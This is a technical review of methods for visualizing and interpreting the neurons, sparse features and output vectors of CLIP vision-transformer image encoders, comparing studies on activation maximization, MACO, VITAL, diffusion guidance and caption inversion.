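Choosing the neurons at random removed the main weakness of the 2022 examples. Early-layer neurons in all five models usually gave simple patterns. In later layers, the ImageNet-21K, MAE and SAM neurons seemed to respond most strongly to particular textures, and the DINOv2 neurons to complex abstract shapes. Late CLIP neurons appeared to respond to "patterns of semantic entities", meaning recognizable kinds of things.

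In an additional figure, Ramtoula and colleagues include an untrained ViT with random weights. If its images looked like CLIP's, the optimization method itself would be producing the patterns. They conclude that the patterns come from what the models learned, though they do not describe the untrained model's images in words. This control can't show that an image represents its neuron correctly, because a trained neuron may also respond strongly to things missing from its optimized image.

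The settings differ somewhat from those of 2022:

| | Ghiasi and colleagues | Ramtoula and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP encoders | ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 |
| Neurons | Five discussed, plus galleries | Random sample |
| Steps | 400 | 400 |
| Learning rate for CLIP | 0.1 at the start | 1.0 |
| Total variation | 0.00005 | Strength 0.0005, coefficient 0.1 |
| Real photographs for comparison | Yes | No |
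| Untrained ViT for comparison | No | Yes |

If the program multiplies the two total variation numbers, the result is 0.00005, the same as in 2022. The learning rate matters more for the comparison, because Ramtoula and colleagues used 1.0 for CLIP and MAE but 0.1 for the other models. Some of the visible difference between CLIP and DINOv2 may therefore come from step size. MAE is a better comparison because it had the same learning rate as CLIP, and its late neurons still gave textures instead of recognizable things.

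The study therefore gives some independent support to the 2022 finding, at least for ViT-B/16. But the descriptions are the researchers' own impressions. They did not count how many images were recognizable or ask anyone to identify an image without knowing which model it came from. They also do not specify whether the neurons belong to the wide feed-forward vectors or to a narrower part of the block, which would affect the comparison with the earlier failures. They list the focus on ViT-B models as a limitation of their overall work and say that larger models remain to be evaluated.

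Other recent papers study ViT neurons or optimized images but don't add to the results for CLIP. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) also uses the wide feed-forward entries as its neurons and calls the internal organization of ViT neurons "relatively unexplored". Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, present a framework for the intermediate layers of convolutional networks and ViTs, but their abstract doesn't mention CLIP. *VITAL* (2025) reports that most existing visualization methods struggle to produce interpretable images on more complex architectures such as ViTs, but its experiments use standard ViTs from the PyTorch library.

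### ViT-L/14

ViT-L/14 is much larger than the models Ghiasi and colleagues tested. It has 24 blocks with 4,096 feed-forward neurons each, or 98,304 in total. The evidence on how well their method works for ViT-L/14 is anecdotal and comes mainly from a programmer who publishes as zer0int.

zer0int (2024), in *CLIP-ViT-Visualization*, adapted the 2022 code to all of OpenAI's CLIP models. The description warns that one neuron may produce a cat or a rose while another produces explicit or violent content. This suggests that some of the images are recognizable, but it doesn't say for which models or how often.

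A second project, zer0int's *CLIP DeepDream*, describes the layers of ViT-L/14 in more detail. The first layers produce lines, zigzags and other simple geometric structures, and the middle layers progress from textures to complex concepts. The layers closest to the output produce "a noisy mess of many many things". zer0int recommends layers 12 to 19, counting from 0 to 23, for attractive pictures.

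This order resembles the progression from textures to objects that Ghiasi and colleagues saw in smaller ViTs, except for the confusing images from the last layers. But unlike single-neuron visualization, DeepDream usually starts from an existing picture, finds the neurons that this picture activates most and changes the picture to activate them more. Some of what appears therefore comes from the starting picture, and several neurons may contribute. A confusing image from the last layers could be a mixture of several neurons that would each look clear on their own. zer0int also chose the recommended layers by how their images look, which is a poor guide to how accurately the images describe the neurons.

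The most promising material is zer0int's *CLIP-ViT-L-14-336-L20-features*, a dataset for layer 20 of ViT-L/14@336, a version of the model that takes 336-pixel images. The dataset contains 8,192 image and caption files, and its Hugging Face page lists about 4,100 rows. These counts are consistent with one image and one caption for each of the layer's 4,096 neurons.

One caption describes a colourful background with the word "love". If the word is legible, the image resembles the one for the South Africa neuron in RN50x4, which contained the word "Imbewu", and it would give researchers a specific hypothesis to test with photographs of couples, drawings of hearts and pictures of the written word. Another caption mentions only a very colourful background with lots of small objects, which gives almost no clue to what the neuron detects. Two captions are too few to show which kind of image is more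 common.

The dataset seems to cover a whole layer instead of a selection of neurons, which would make a proper test fairly easy. Researchers could draw 100 neurons at random, ask people to describe their optimized images, and check the descriptions against real photographs that activate the same neurons. The success rate would have a margin of error of at most about 10 percentage points, which is enough to tell whether most of the layer can be visualized or only a few neurons.

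zer0int has also published *clip-resnet-classic-deepdream* (2025), which runs DeepDream on CLIP's ResNets and includes a CLIP ViT for comparison. Running both backbones in one project removes some differences in the code, but the comparison still concerns DeepDream pictures and not single neurons.

### OpenCLIP

Even anecdotal results with this method are hard to find for the ViTs of OpenCLIP, the open-source reimplementation of CLIP training. Forum posts about these models have focused on sparse features instead of neurons. For instance, *a suite of vision sparse autoencoders* describes dictionaries of 65,536 sparse features for several layers of an OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, and says that its developers have not demonstrated anything "to a high degree of rigor". It does not include optimized images of single neurons.

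*Interpreting and Steering Features in Images* shows artificial images for sparse features of the much larger OpenCLIP ViT-bigG/14. The author set a sparse feature to 7.5 times its maximum activation and had an image generator redraw a standard picture accordingly. A person judged that 88% of 200 randomly chosen images clearly showed the intended change. This success rate is higher than the one for the ResNet neurons, but the two aren't comparable. The generator can already make realistic images, and its output shows what a strong feature adds to a picture. Activation maximization instead searches for pixels that make the encoder activate the feature, and the 88% doesn't show how often that would give a clear result.

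## Do stronger constraints on the image give clearer results for ViT encoders?

Ghiasi and colleagues obtained recognizable images from CLIP ViTs in 2022 by adding noise during the optimization. Other researchers have tried to restrict more directly which images the optimization can produce, but they mostly tested their methods on image classifiers. Applying their results to CLIP therefore requires some guesswork.

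### Too much fine detail

Fel and colleagues compared optimized images with photographs. They used the 2017 Fourier method to make ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with a ViT classifier. They then measured the average strength of each spatial frequency in these images and in ImageNet's training photographs. The optimized images had far more energy at high frequencies, which carry fine detail. Images made with older convolutional networks, such as VGG, did not have this excess.

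Fel and colleagues suspect that the Fourier method's initial bias toward low frequencies is too weak in very deep networks, where high frequencies eventually grow anyway. The method also failed on a modern ResNet, so the transformer architecture can't be the only cause.

### Fixing the strength of every wave

Each wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. Fel and colleagues' method, MACO (magnitude-constrained optimization), sets the magnitudes to their average over a large set of photographs and adjusts only the phases. The image is

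x = F⁻¹(r·e^{iφ})

where r holds the fixed magnitudes, φ holds the phases, and F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which adds the waves up into an image. This halves the number of adjustable values and removes the need for a penalty. It also fits experiments in which people's recognition of objects depended more on phase than on magnitude.

For example, if a wave fits exactly once into a row of four pixels, pixel n (counting from 0) differs from the average brightness by r·cos(90°·n + φ). With r = 2 and φ = 0°, the differences are 2, 0, −2 and 0. With φ = 90°, they are 0, −2, 0 and 2. Changing the phase φ slides the wave along the row without changing its height.

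Suppose a neuron's activation is the first pixel minus the third, which equals 2r·cos φ, or 4·cos φ with r fixed at 2. At φ = 90°, the activation is 0. Gradient ascent moves the phase φ to 0°, where the activation reaches its maximum of 4. The older method could also raise r, and with r = 20 the activation would be 40.

Phases also determine the shape the waves form together. For example, a fine wave of magnitude 0.5 that alternates from pixel to pixel can be added to the row in two ways. If it starts with a crest, the row becomes 2.5, −0.5, −1.5 and −0.5, with one bright pixel. If it starts with a trough, the row becomes 1.5, 0.5, −2.5 and 0.5, with one dark pixel. The program can produce either shape, but it can't make the fine wave strong enough to dominate the row.

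The constraint also rules out some legitimate images. Evenly spaced stripes have nearly all their energy in a few waves, but MACO gives every wave its average strength in natural images. A plain background behind a written word is also difficult, because the energy of all the waves has to appear somewhere in the image. MACO may therefore work poorly for CLIP neurons that respond to writing or repetition. Fel and colleagues did not test such neurons, but they acknowledge that an informative image may need to depart from the spectrum of natural images.

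MACO uses only two random transformations. At each step, it adds a little uniform noise and enlarges a random crop that covers about 25% of the image on average. It also records which parts of the image had the largest gradients during optimization, and can then make the other parts transparent.

### How much MACO helped

Fel and colleagues made 500 images of ImageNet classes for each of three classifiers: a ResNet, a standard ViT and FlexiViT, a ViT that works with patches of different sizes. They then showed the images to six other classifiers and recorded how often these recognized the intended class. The averages over the six are:

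| Classifier used to make the images | Fourier method | MACO |
|---|---|---|
| ResNetV2 | 38% | 91% |
| FlexiViT | 40% | 81% |
| ViT | 40% | 64% |

MACO helped with all three networks, but least with the standard ViT. MACO's images also resembled photographs more closely as measured by FID, which compares the features of two sets of images and is lower when the sets are more similar. For the ViT, FID fell only from 258 to 242.

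Another experiment, on FlexiViT, suggests that fixing the magnitudes isn't enough on its own. Without noise and crops, MACO's FID was 324.5, slightly worse than the 312.5 of the Fourier method without transformations. With transformations, MACO reached 208.1 and the Fourier method 259.0. The constraint seems to work mainly by making noise and crops more effective. Adding noise and crops to MACO made the images more natural but lowered the class unit's activation from 11.7 to about 5.

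#### The human study

Fel and colleagues also tested 174 people to see whether the images helped them predict a network's behaviour. In each trial, participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and chose the copy they thought would activate a class unit more. Some participants saw MACO images for that unit, others saw images from the Fourier method, and a control group saw neither.

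MACO's images gave a significant advantage over seeing no images, but the Fourier images did not. The larger of MACO's two effects, for images without transparency, multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.5. With that effect, someone who would be right 60% of the time without images would be right about 79% of the time with them.

The ViT was significantly harder to interpret than either ResNet-50 or VGG16, but its optimized images weren't necessarily worse. The statistical analysis assumed that MACO helped equally with every network, and allowing for different benefits did not improve the fit. In that analysis, the ViT trials were harder for everyone, including people who had seen no optimized images.

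Every unit in the study stood for an output class, such as "peacock" or "hot dog". Fel and colleagues also show MACO images for channels inside both ViTs, but they did not test whether people could interpret these images.

### MACO below the output layer

Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, applied MACO to the vector that an image encoder passes to its classification layer. For each photograph, they found the six entries that contributed most to the predicted class and optimized an image to increase their sum. They checked whether the network assigned the new image to the same class. They repeated the test using six features from a sparse autoencoder instead of the vector's entries.

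| Network | Six entries | Six sparse features |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 classifier | 92% | 83% |
| ResNet-50 trained with DINO | 79% | 48% |
| ViT classifier | 11% | 99% |
| ViT-S/8 trained with DINO | 8% | 89% |

DINO trains a network on images without labels. With either kind of training, MACO worked well on single entries of the ResNets' vectors but almost never on single entries of the ViTs' vectors. Yamauchi and colleagues attribute the poor results on ViTs to entangled representations, in which each entry of the vector contributes to many concepts.

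The way they chose the entries may be another reason. The last activations of a ResNet are never negative, because they come after a ReLU, but a ViT's can be. An entry of −3 with a weight of −2 for the predicted class contributes +6 and could be among the top six. But the published objective increases the sum of the entries. If it pushed this entry to +3, the contribution would become −6 and count against the class. The problem should be rare for sparse features, because the autoencoder keeps only the largest values, which are mostly positive. Some of the ViTs' apparent failure may therefore come from the choice of objective.

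A network can confidently classify a pattern that looks like noise, so the 99% also doesn't mean that a person could recognize the images. Yamauchi and colleagues, like Fel and colleagues, did not use MACO on the image encoder of a CLIP or OpenCLIP model. They used CLIP only to match the finished images with written descriptions.

### Matching the activations of photographs

*VITAL* optimizes an image so that its activations in several layers match the distribution produced by reference images, rather than maximizing a unit's activation. For an output unit, the references are random images of its class. For an inner neuron, they are the image patches that activate it most.

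The program compares two distributions by sorting the activations in each and matching them by rank. Suppose a channel has activations of 5, 1 and 9 at three positions in the optimized image, and 4, 2 and 0 in a reference photograph. The targets for 9, 5 and 1 are then 4, 2 and 0. The loss is the average squared difference, (5² + 3² + 1²)/3 ≈ 11.7, and reducing it lowers all three activations. The repeated motifs of ordinary optimized images raise the loss unless the photographs contain similar repetition.

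Matching raw activations would also copy irrelevant parts of the photographs into the optimized image, such as grass if most pictures of a bird's beak include it. For inner neurons, the program therefore multiplies each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the neuron. The filter in the 2021 faceted objective for CLIP's ResNets works similarly.

The researchers compared the methods on several ImageNet classifiers, including two large ViTs. They measured how often the classifier itself recognized the intended class, and how often CLIP ViT-B/32 did:

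| Images for | Recognized by | Fourier method | MACO | VITAL | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | The same ViT | 25.3% | 44.3% | 99.8% | Not given |
| ViT-L/16 | CLIP | 1.7% | 3.9% | 68.2% | 64.8% |
| ViT-L/32 | The same ViT | 17.0% | 24.9% | 89.6% | Not given |
| ViT-L/32 | CLIP | 10.3% | 17.5% | 56.0% | 65.8% |

These are large improvements, but VITAL also used more information than MACO. It used photographs of a class as the target for its images of that class, while MACO used only average magnitudes over photographs of all kinds. For ViT-L/16, CLIP even recognized VITAL's images slightly more often than real photographs. This shows that the images are typical of their class, but they may not show what the ViT uses to recognize it.

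A study with 58 participants has a similar weakness. In one part, participants rated how well an optimized image for an inner neuron matched the image crops that activated this neuron most. VITAL's images were rated highest, but VITAL optimizes its images to match such crops. In a fairer part, participants described optimized images of classes in their own words, without seeing the class name or any photographs. Their descriptions were closer to the correct class for VITAL's images than for the other methods' images.

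For CLIP, relying on reference photographs would remove one of the main advantages of optimized images. The word "Imbewu" in the image for the South Africa neuron was convincing because the researchers had not supplied it. In a VITAL image, such a word might come from a reference photograph. The relevance estimate reduces this risk but depends on another approximate method. *VITAL* leaves both a version designed for ViTs and CLIP's ViTs to future work.

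### Letting a diffusion model draw the image

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from noise and removing a little of it at each step. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses one to visualize sparse features, in a method called EnergyDPS. At each step, EnergyDPS predicts the finished image, runs it through the network under study and changes the image slightly to increase the feature's activation.

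Its aim is to draw images from the distribution

q(x) ∝ p(x)·exp(β·s(x))

where p(x) is how likely the diffusion model is to produce image x on its own, s(x) is the feature's activation, and β sets the strength of the guidance. Suppose the model could produce only three kinds of image:

| Kind of image | Activation | Share at β = 0 | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph without the feature's subject | 0 | 90% | 13% | 0.2% |
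| Photograph with the subject | 4 | 9.9% | 81% | 64% |
| Artificial pattern | 6 | 0.1% | 6% | 35% |

Plain activation maximization would select the artificial pattern because it has the highest activation. Moderate guidance mostly produces photographs of the subject, and stronger guidance produces more and more artificial patterns.

Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on 100 randomly chosen sparse features of a DINOv3 encoder, which was trained on images without captions. They compared it with MACO and with DiffExplainer, which steers an image generator by adjusting its text prompt. They tuned the methods to reach similar activations. Four people and two language models described what each set of four images had in common and rated its clarity from 1 to 4, without knowing which method produced the images. The human ratings averaged 2.92 for EnergyDPS, 1.95 for DiffExplainer and 1.92 for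 MACO.

These ratings measure whether the images share a clear theme, but not whether that theme explains how the feature responds to other images. The paper calls the encoder "DINOv3 ResNeXt Large", and ResNeXt is a convolutional design, so the results also provide no direct evidence about ViTs.

#### Who is responsible for what the image shows?

Fel and colleagues avoided learned image generators because nobody can separate the generator's contribution from the network's. VITAL considers diffusion models promising but warns that they could introduce their own artifacts.

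Zhou and colleagues reply that older methods have the same problem. A penalty on fine detail is also an assumption about what images look like, so the resulting images reflect the researcher's preferences as well as the feature. They also argue that natural images are a reasonable reference because people understand them and the network was trained on them. They concede that their method may favour natural-looking images and miss unnatural ones that matter to how the network works, and they do not claim that realism makes an image a good explanation.

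The reply is partly persuasive, because MACO's average magnitudes are also a prior. But those magnitudes contain no objects, whereas a diffusion model can add a whole bird in a meadow when the feature requires only a curved edge. More of the image therefore needs an independent check when the prior can add more content.

In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues guided a diffusion model with both a sparse feature and a text prompt scored by CLIP. As they strengthened the prompt's influence, the images changed considerably, but the feature's activation stayed between about 16 and 18. They present this as an argument against text guidance. It also means that very different images can activate a feature about equally, so without a prompt, the diffusion model has to determine whatever the feature doesn't.

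A generator trained mainly on photographs is a particular problem for CLIP's multimodal neurons, because it would rarely produce drawings or written words. Its images could make these neurons look like ordinary object detectors.

### Generating and editing images for sparse features

*SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) maximized sparse features without a learned generator in a ten-class ResNet-18 classifier. For one feature, the optimized image changed from noise to round shapes and then to objects with the texture of a golf ball. Flovik also trained a sparse autoencoder on a ViT-B/16 classifier, but checked its features by mapping the relevant regions in real photographs instead of optimizing images.

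*From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) starts from a real image and changes one sparse feature. This helps when the photographs that activate a feature most leave its meaning unclear. For example, one feature's top images showed birds with pale tail feathers, so it could have represented the colour, the pose or a bird in flight. Increasing the feature made the tail whiter, which suggested that it represented colour.

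To make such an edit, the program multiplies the feature's activation by a factor γ and changes the patch token accordingly:

h′ = h + (γ − 1)·z·w

Here h is the original token, z is the feature's activation, and w is the feature's direction. If h = (1, 2), z = 3 and w = (0.5, 0), doubling the feature gives (2.5, 2), and removing it gives (−0.5, 2). The program changes only the patches where the feature is most active. A decoder trained to reconstruct images from patch tokens then turns the result into a picture.

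Gu and colleagues tested the method on DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. Like CLIP, SigLIP 2 was trained on images and text. Of the encoders in these experiments, only OpenCLIP ViT-bigG/14 is more similar to CLIP, and an earlier forum post used an image generator to illustrate its sparse features.

To measure whether the edits were informative, they asked a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, which of two unfamiliar photographs would activate a feature more. It saw real images with high and low activations, either with or without the edited images. For SigLIP 2, the edited images increased its accuracy on all four datasets:

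| Dataset | Real images only | Real and edited images |
|---|---|---|
| NABirds | 67.9% | 69.2% |
| CUB (birds) | 69.7% | 71.1% |
| Cars | 69.4% | 71.0% |
| ImageNet | 73.5% | 73.9% |

The gains are small, and the one on ImageNet could easily be due to chance. For DINOv3, accuracy fell from 76.9% to 76.2% on ImageNet but rose on the other three datasets. Adding real images with low activations had helped more, raising SigLIP 2's score on NABirds from 61.0% to 67.9%. Still, measuring accuracy is a better test than rating how clear an image looks, because a misleading edit could lower the score.

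The edits were also imprecise. Changing a patch feature moved its measured activation in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. For class-token features, which the researchers changed indirectly through combinations of patch features, the figure was 87.0%. Gu and colleagues attribute the errors to the limits of the sparse autoencoders and the decoder. Even when an edited picture shows a whiter tail, the feature's activation may not have increased, so it is worth running the picture through the encoder again to check.

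## What appears when an image is optimized to match a whole caption?

Caption inversion targets the image encoder's final vector, whereas activation maximization targets one neuron, class or sparse feature at a time. Gradient ascent starts from noise and changes the image until its vector points in nearly the same direction as a caption's vector. Any caption can be the target, even one that describes something nobody has photographed.

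Suppose the final vector had only two entries and the caption's vector were (0.6, 0.8). An image with the vector (3, 4) would have a cosine similarity of 1, the maximum, because only the direction counts. An image with the vector (10, 0) would have a similarity of only 0.6, but maximizing the first entry alone would favour it. Caption inversion constrains all the entries together. ViT-B/16 has 512 entries, and each combines contributions from many hidden neurons. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) accordingly distinguishes inversion from activation maximization and uses it to study the geometry of CLIP's vector space rather than to visualize neurons.

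### The method of 2024

Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, look for the image x that solves

maxₓ { cos(V(A(x)), T(p)) − αTV(x) − β‖x‖₁ }

where V is the image encoder, T is the text encoder, p is the caption and A is a random alteration. The penalties are the total variation and the sum of the absolute pixel values. (The published formula adds the penalties, but they have to lower the score to work as penalties.)

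At each step, the program improves a batch of altered copies of the image. It rotates each copy by up to 30 degrees, shifts it by up to a tenth of its width, rescales it by a factor between 0.7 and 1.2, and changes its colours. It also adds Gaussian noise to about half the copies. As in activation maximization, these changes suppress patterns that depend on exact pixel values.

The optimization runs for 3,400 steps. The image starts at 64 × 64 pixels and grows to 128 × 128 after 900 steps and 224 × 224 after 1,800. It has 12,288 adjustable numbers at the smallest size and 150,528 at the largest, so the broad layout forms before fine patterns can appear.

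### Blended concepts

Most of the published images come from ViT-B/16. The caption "panda mad scientist mixing sparkling chemicals" produced a picture that fits the description, and the names of film stars produced recognizable faces. The image for "an interested person" had enlarged ears, which Kazemi and colleagues take as a sign of attentive listening. They show one caption inverted with several models, but they judged the images by eye and did not measure the effect of model size.

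Optimization can produce this kind of blend even if CLIP doesn't understand how the parts of a caption relate. If adding a panda raises the image's similarity to the caption, and adding test tubes raises it further, gradient ascent will add both. The caption "A big dog chasing a small kitten" produced an image of a big kitten chasing a small dog. This agrees with earlier evidence that shuffling the words of a caption barely changes CLIP's scores.

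### Gender

Researchers had already found biased associations in single ResNet neurons. To look for them in the final vector, Kazemi and colleagues used ViT-B/16 to optimize 100 images to match each of ten captions, then used another CLIP model, ViT-B/32, to classify each image as showing a man or a woman. It classified all the images for a nurse, a kindergarten teacher and a midwife as showing women, compared with between one and three of the 100 images each for a firefighter, a construction worker and a mechanic.

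Of the 100 images optimized to match "A successful student in university", 98 showed men. Men were about as common for nearly every other caption that named no profession, including those describing a high-paying job (96), a low-paying job (97) and a criminal (96). These results reflect a male default more than a link between men and success.

The percentages also exaggerate the strength of the association, because they reflect which gender scores higher but not by how much. If a picture of a male student can reach a similarity of 0.41 with the caption, and an equally good picture of a female student can reach 0.40, gradient ascent will tend to produce the man in almost every run.

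Using ViT-B/32 as the judge is another problem because it may share the bias. If an image shows a garage and a figure without a clear face, the judge could classify the figure as a man because of the garage. When the caption specified a gender, the judge's classification matched it more than 99% of the time, so the judge can classify clear cases, but this doesn't show how it classifies unclear ones.

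### Sexual content from harmless captions

Some captions with no sexual meaning produced images that a safety filter flagged. Kazemi and colleagues inverted the names of nine actors and singers 100 times each and ran the results through the safety checker of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. They did this for three versions of ViT-B/16: OpenAI's, and two OpenCLIP models trained on the public datasets LAION-400M and LAION-2B. Averaged over the names, the shares of flagged images were:

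| Training data | Names of five women | Names of four men |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's | 66.2% | 14.0% |
| LAION-400M | 36.8% | 11.0% |
| LAION-2B | 17.2% | 10.5% |

Since the backbone was the same each time, the differences must come from the training data or some other part of the training. But the shares for individual women varied widely around the averages. With OpenAI's model, they ranged from 9% to 94%, and the name with 9% rose to 50% with the LAION-400M model. A different choice of nine names could have changed the averages considerably.

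The caption "A beautiful landscape" also produced flagged images in three runs, each starting from different noise. To find out why, the researchers ranked 11,913 words by their similarity to the caption's vector. The closest 20 were harmless, such as "scenic" and "mountains". The words closest to the finished image's vector were nearly all slurs and obscenities. Chance can't explain this, because only about one in six of the ranked words came from collections of offensive words or body parts. However, many of the closest words were insults containing "head", which are weak evidence of what the picture shows. An image can move toward its caption in the vector space and still end up closest to strange words.

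Kazemi and colleagues conclude that OpenAI's undisclosed training data probably contains a considerable amount of explicit material. The comparison of women's and men's names supports this better than the landscape example does. But Stable Diffusion's safety checker is built on a CLIP image encoder, so its results aren't independent of CLIP, and an optimized image might trigger it without looking explicit to a person. The researchers also caution that what CLIP produces when used as a generator may not appear in its ordinary uses.

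They used inversion to compare training sets for a ResNet too. A ResNet-50 trained on OpenAI's 400 million pairs gave clearly better images than ones trained on 12 or 15 million pairs. They suspect the amount of data explains this, but the datasets also differ in content, and the evidence is a set of example pictures.

### Several resolutions and several encoders

Text-to-image systems usually use a trained generator to produce the image. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), for instance, trained a diffusion model to turn CLIP's image vectors back into pictures. These pictures also show which features of an image the vectors preserve or lose.

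Direct Ascent Synthesis (DAS), published by Fort and Whitaker in 2025, uses no generator and leaves CLIP unchanged. It optimizes the image at several resolutions, essentially treating it as a sum of grids that range from very coarse to full size, each scaled to cover the whole picture.

If a row of four pixels also has one coarse number that brightens all four, the coarse number's gradient is the sum of the pixels' gradients. When those are (1, 1, 1, 1), the sum is 4, so a step of 0.1 raises each pixel by 0.1 directly and by 0.4 through the coarse number, or 0.5 in total. When they are (1, −1, 1, −1), the sum is zero and each pixel changes by only 0.1. Broad shapes therefore grow five times as fast as the fine pattern. As with the Fourier parameterization, this changes the path the optimization takes but not which images are possible.

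DAS can also match the caption in several encoders at once. In *Implicit Inversion Turns CLIP into a Decoder*, D'Orazio, Briglia and colleagues (2026) compared DAS with the 2024 method and with their own, which runs on OpenAI's ViT-B/32. Their method adjusts the weights of a small network that maps a pixel's position to its colour, rather than adjusting the pixels directly. It begins with the layers that produce broad shapes.

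The full method starts from a blurred photograph whose caption resembles the target, and it pulls the result toward the vectors of similar photographs. CLIP places captions and images in slightly different regions, so the method also rotates the caption's vector toward the image region. A plain version starts from random weights and uses no photographs.

| Method | CLIP models used at once | FID | Similarity to the caption (× 100) |
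|---|---|---|---|
| Caption inversion of 2024 | 1 | 140.1 | 61.4 |
| DAS | 1 | 161.8 | 22.7 |
| DAS | 3 | 121.6 | 36.9 |
| Small network, plain version | 1 | 92.7 | 46.9 |
| Small network, full version | 1 | 72.5 | 38.6 |

These results are for captions from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and a lower FID is better. Although the comparison comes from the developers of one of the methods, it shows that similarity is a poor measure of image quality. The 2024 method has by far the highest similarity but the second-worst FID, which D'Orazio and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the caption's vector. Their full version produces more natural-looking images than the plain one, but the images match the caption less closely.

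How much the rotation helps is less clear. In a smaller test with 1,000 captions, FID (lower is better) was 107.1 for the full method, 185.1 without the schedule that begins with broad shapes, and 111.3 without both the schedule and the rotation. Removing the rotation as well seems to have reversed most of the increase in FID, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that every component contributes.

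#### Does averaging hide the defects of each encoder?

Using three encoders instead of one lowered DAS's FID by about a quarter, probably because the meaningless patterns that raise one encoder's score rarely raise the others'.

Suppose each encoder's gradient is the sum of a shared part of length 1, which produces something visible, and an encoder-specific part of length 3, which is noise. With one encoder, the shared part accounts for 1/(1 + 9) = 10% of the squared length. Averaging the gradients of three encoders leaves the shared part at length 1 and, if the noise parts point in unrelated directions, reduces the squared length of the noise from 9 to 3. The shared part then accounts for 1/(1 + 3) = 25%.

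Averaging across encoders removes the differences between them along with the noise. The three versions of ViT-B/16 in the safety test responded very differently to the same names, and an image optimized for all three at once could not have revealed which of them had the problem. Any bias that all the encoders learned from similar web data would remain, and might stand out more clearly. An ensemble is a reasonable choice for making pictures, but studying a particular encoder requires images optimized for that encoder alone.

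### How much of the structure comes from the encoder?

Without alterations or other aids, optimizing an image with ordinary CLIP produces little that a person can recognize. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, started from a plain grey image and maximized its similarity to the vector of a photograph. Ordinary CLIP produced only adversarial noise, while a version fine-tuned to resist such noise reconstructed the photograph's subject.

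Ganz and Elad (2023), in *CLIPAG*, used similar fine-tuning to make images from captions. In the comparison by D'Orazio and colleagues, their model's FID of 42.3 was better than that of any method that leaves CLIP unchanged. But in *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024), Ganz and Elad report that CLIPAG relies heavily on averaging over altered copies of the image. They infer that even the fine-tuned model's gradients from a single view are not informative enough to produce a realistic image.

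However, alterations such as rotating or recolouring a picture can't add an object like a panda. The 2024 method and the plain version of the later method also use no photographs in the optimization, so the recognizable shapes must come from the encoder. This is good evidence that the gradients of a CLIP ViT can carry visible structure once something suppresses the noise. The full version of the later method gives weaker evidence because it starts from blurred photographs, which may supply part of the layout.

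### Recovering a photograph from CLIP's output

The target can also be the output for a real photograph, which makes it possible to compare the result with the original. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Visual Secrets*, studied this as a privacy risk, since companies often store such features in place of the images. They searched for an input to a diffusion model that would make it generate an image with the right features. For CLIP ViT-B/32 and 100 ImageNet photographs, they compared this with using only the diffusion model's decoder and with adjusting the pixels directly:

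| Method | SSIM | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels only | 0.11 | 5.78 |
| Decoder only | 0.33 | 9.74 |
| Full diffusion model | 0.50 | 13.2 |

SSIM measures how well the structure of two images agrees, up to 1 for identical images, and PSNR is higher when their pixels differ less. The diffusion model helped a great deal, but the reconstructions were still far from exact. (The researchers also give Inception Scores, some of them below 1, which the standard definition of that score doesn't allow.)

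Zhang and colleagues add that CLIP is "much easier to invert" than a classifier at the same depth. They suggest that CLIP keeps more of the image because it has to serve many tasks, while a classifier can discard whatever doesn't help it name the object. They don't compare the two directly, but their other results are consistent with this. With a ViT classifier, the same method reached an SSIM of 0.91 from the output of layer 5 and only 0.02 from layer 8, whereas CLIP's 0.50 came after all 12 layers.

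The tests used different photographs, though, and the layer-8 test used 30 pictures with simple backgrounds such as sky or snow. The description also doesn't specify which CLIP output was used. This matters because the final vector has 512 numbers, while the tokens of the last block have 50 × 768 = 38,400 and could preserve much more of the layout. The claim is plausible, but a fair test would need the same photographs and equally large outputs.

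### Why a recognizable image says little about single neurons

Suppose the score for the caption "Spider-Man" is 2a + 2b, where neuron a responds to red costumes and neuron b to webs. Another network might have a single Spider-Man neuron s, with s = a + b, and compute the score as 2s. The two scores and their gradients are equal for every image, so caption inversion gives the same picture in both networks. Only maximizing the neurons one by one would show that the first network has no Spider-Man neuron.

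An image optimized to match a caption about San Francisco might well show the Golden Gate Bridge, even though OpenAI's researchers found no San Francisco neuron in CLIP.

Caption inversion could still help researchers search for neurons. They could run the finished image through the encoder, note which feed-forward neurons respond unusually strongly, and test those neurons on photographs, drawings and written words. Kazemi and colleagues did not do this. Their images concern only CLIP's output, and the neurons of ViT-B/16 that produce it remain unidentified.

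## Do CLIP's ViT encoders contain concept features at all?

When an optimized image of a ViT neuron is unclear, the optimization may have failed to show what the neuron detects, or the neuron may not represent a single concept. The "morbidity" and "music" neurons suggest that some neurons in CLIP's ViTs represent a single concept, but two hand-picked examples aren't enough to establish what is typical. Other methods can distinguish between the two explanations without optimizing images, by examining what a part of the network contributes to the output or which real images activate it.

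### What the attention heads contribute

Every block of a ViT adds its results to the class token, so the final image vector is, apart from normalization, a sum with one term for each attention layer and each feed-forward layer. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) measured these direct contributions in OpenCLIP models by mean ablation. To remove a term's dependence on the image, they replaced it with its average over many images, then checked how far zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell.

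Ablating the direct contributions of all feed-forward layers together lowered accuracy only from 70.22% to 67.04% in ViT-B/16 and from 75.25% to 74.12% in ViT-L/14. Ablating every attention layer except the last four also made little difference. Nearly all direct contributions to the output therefore come from the last four attention layers.

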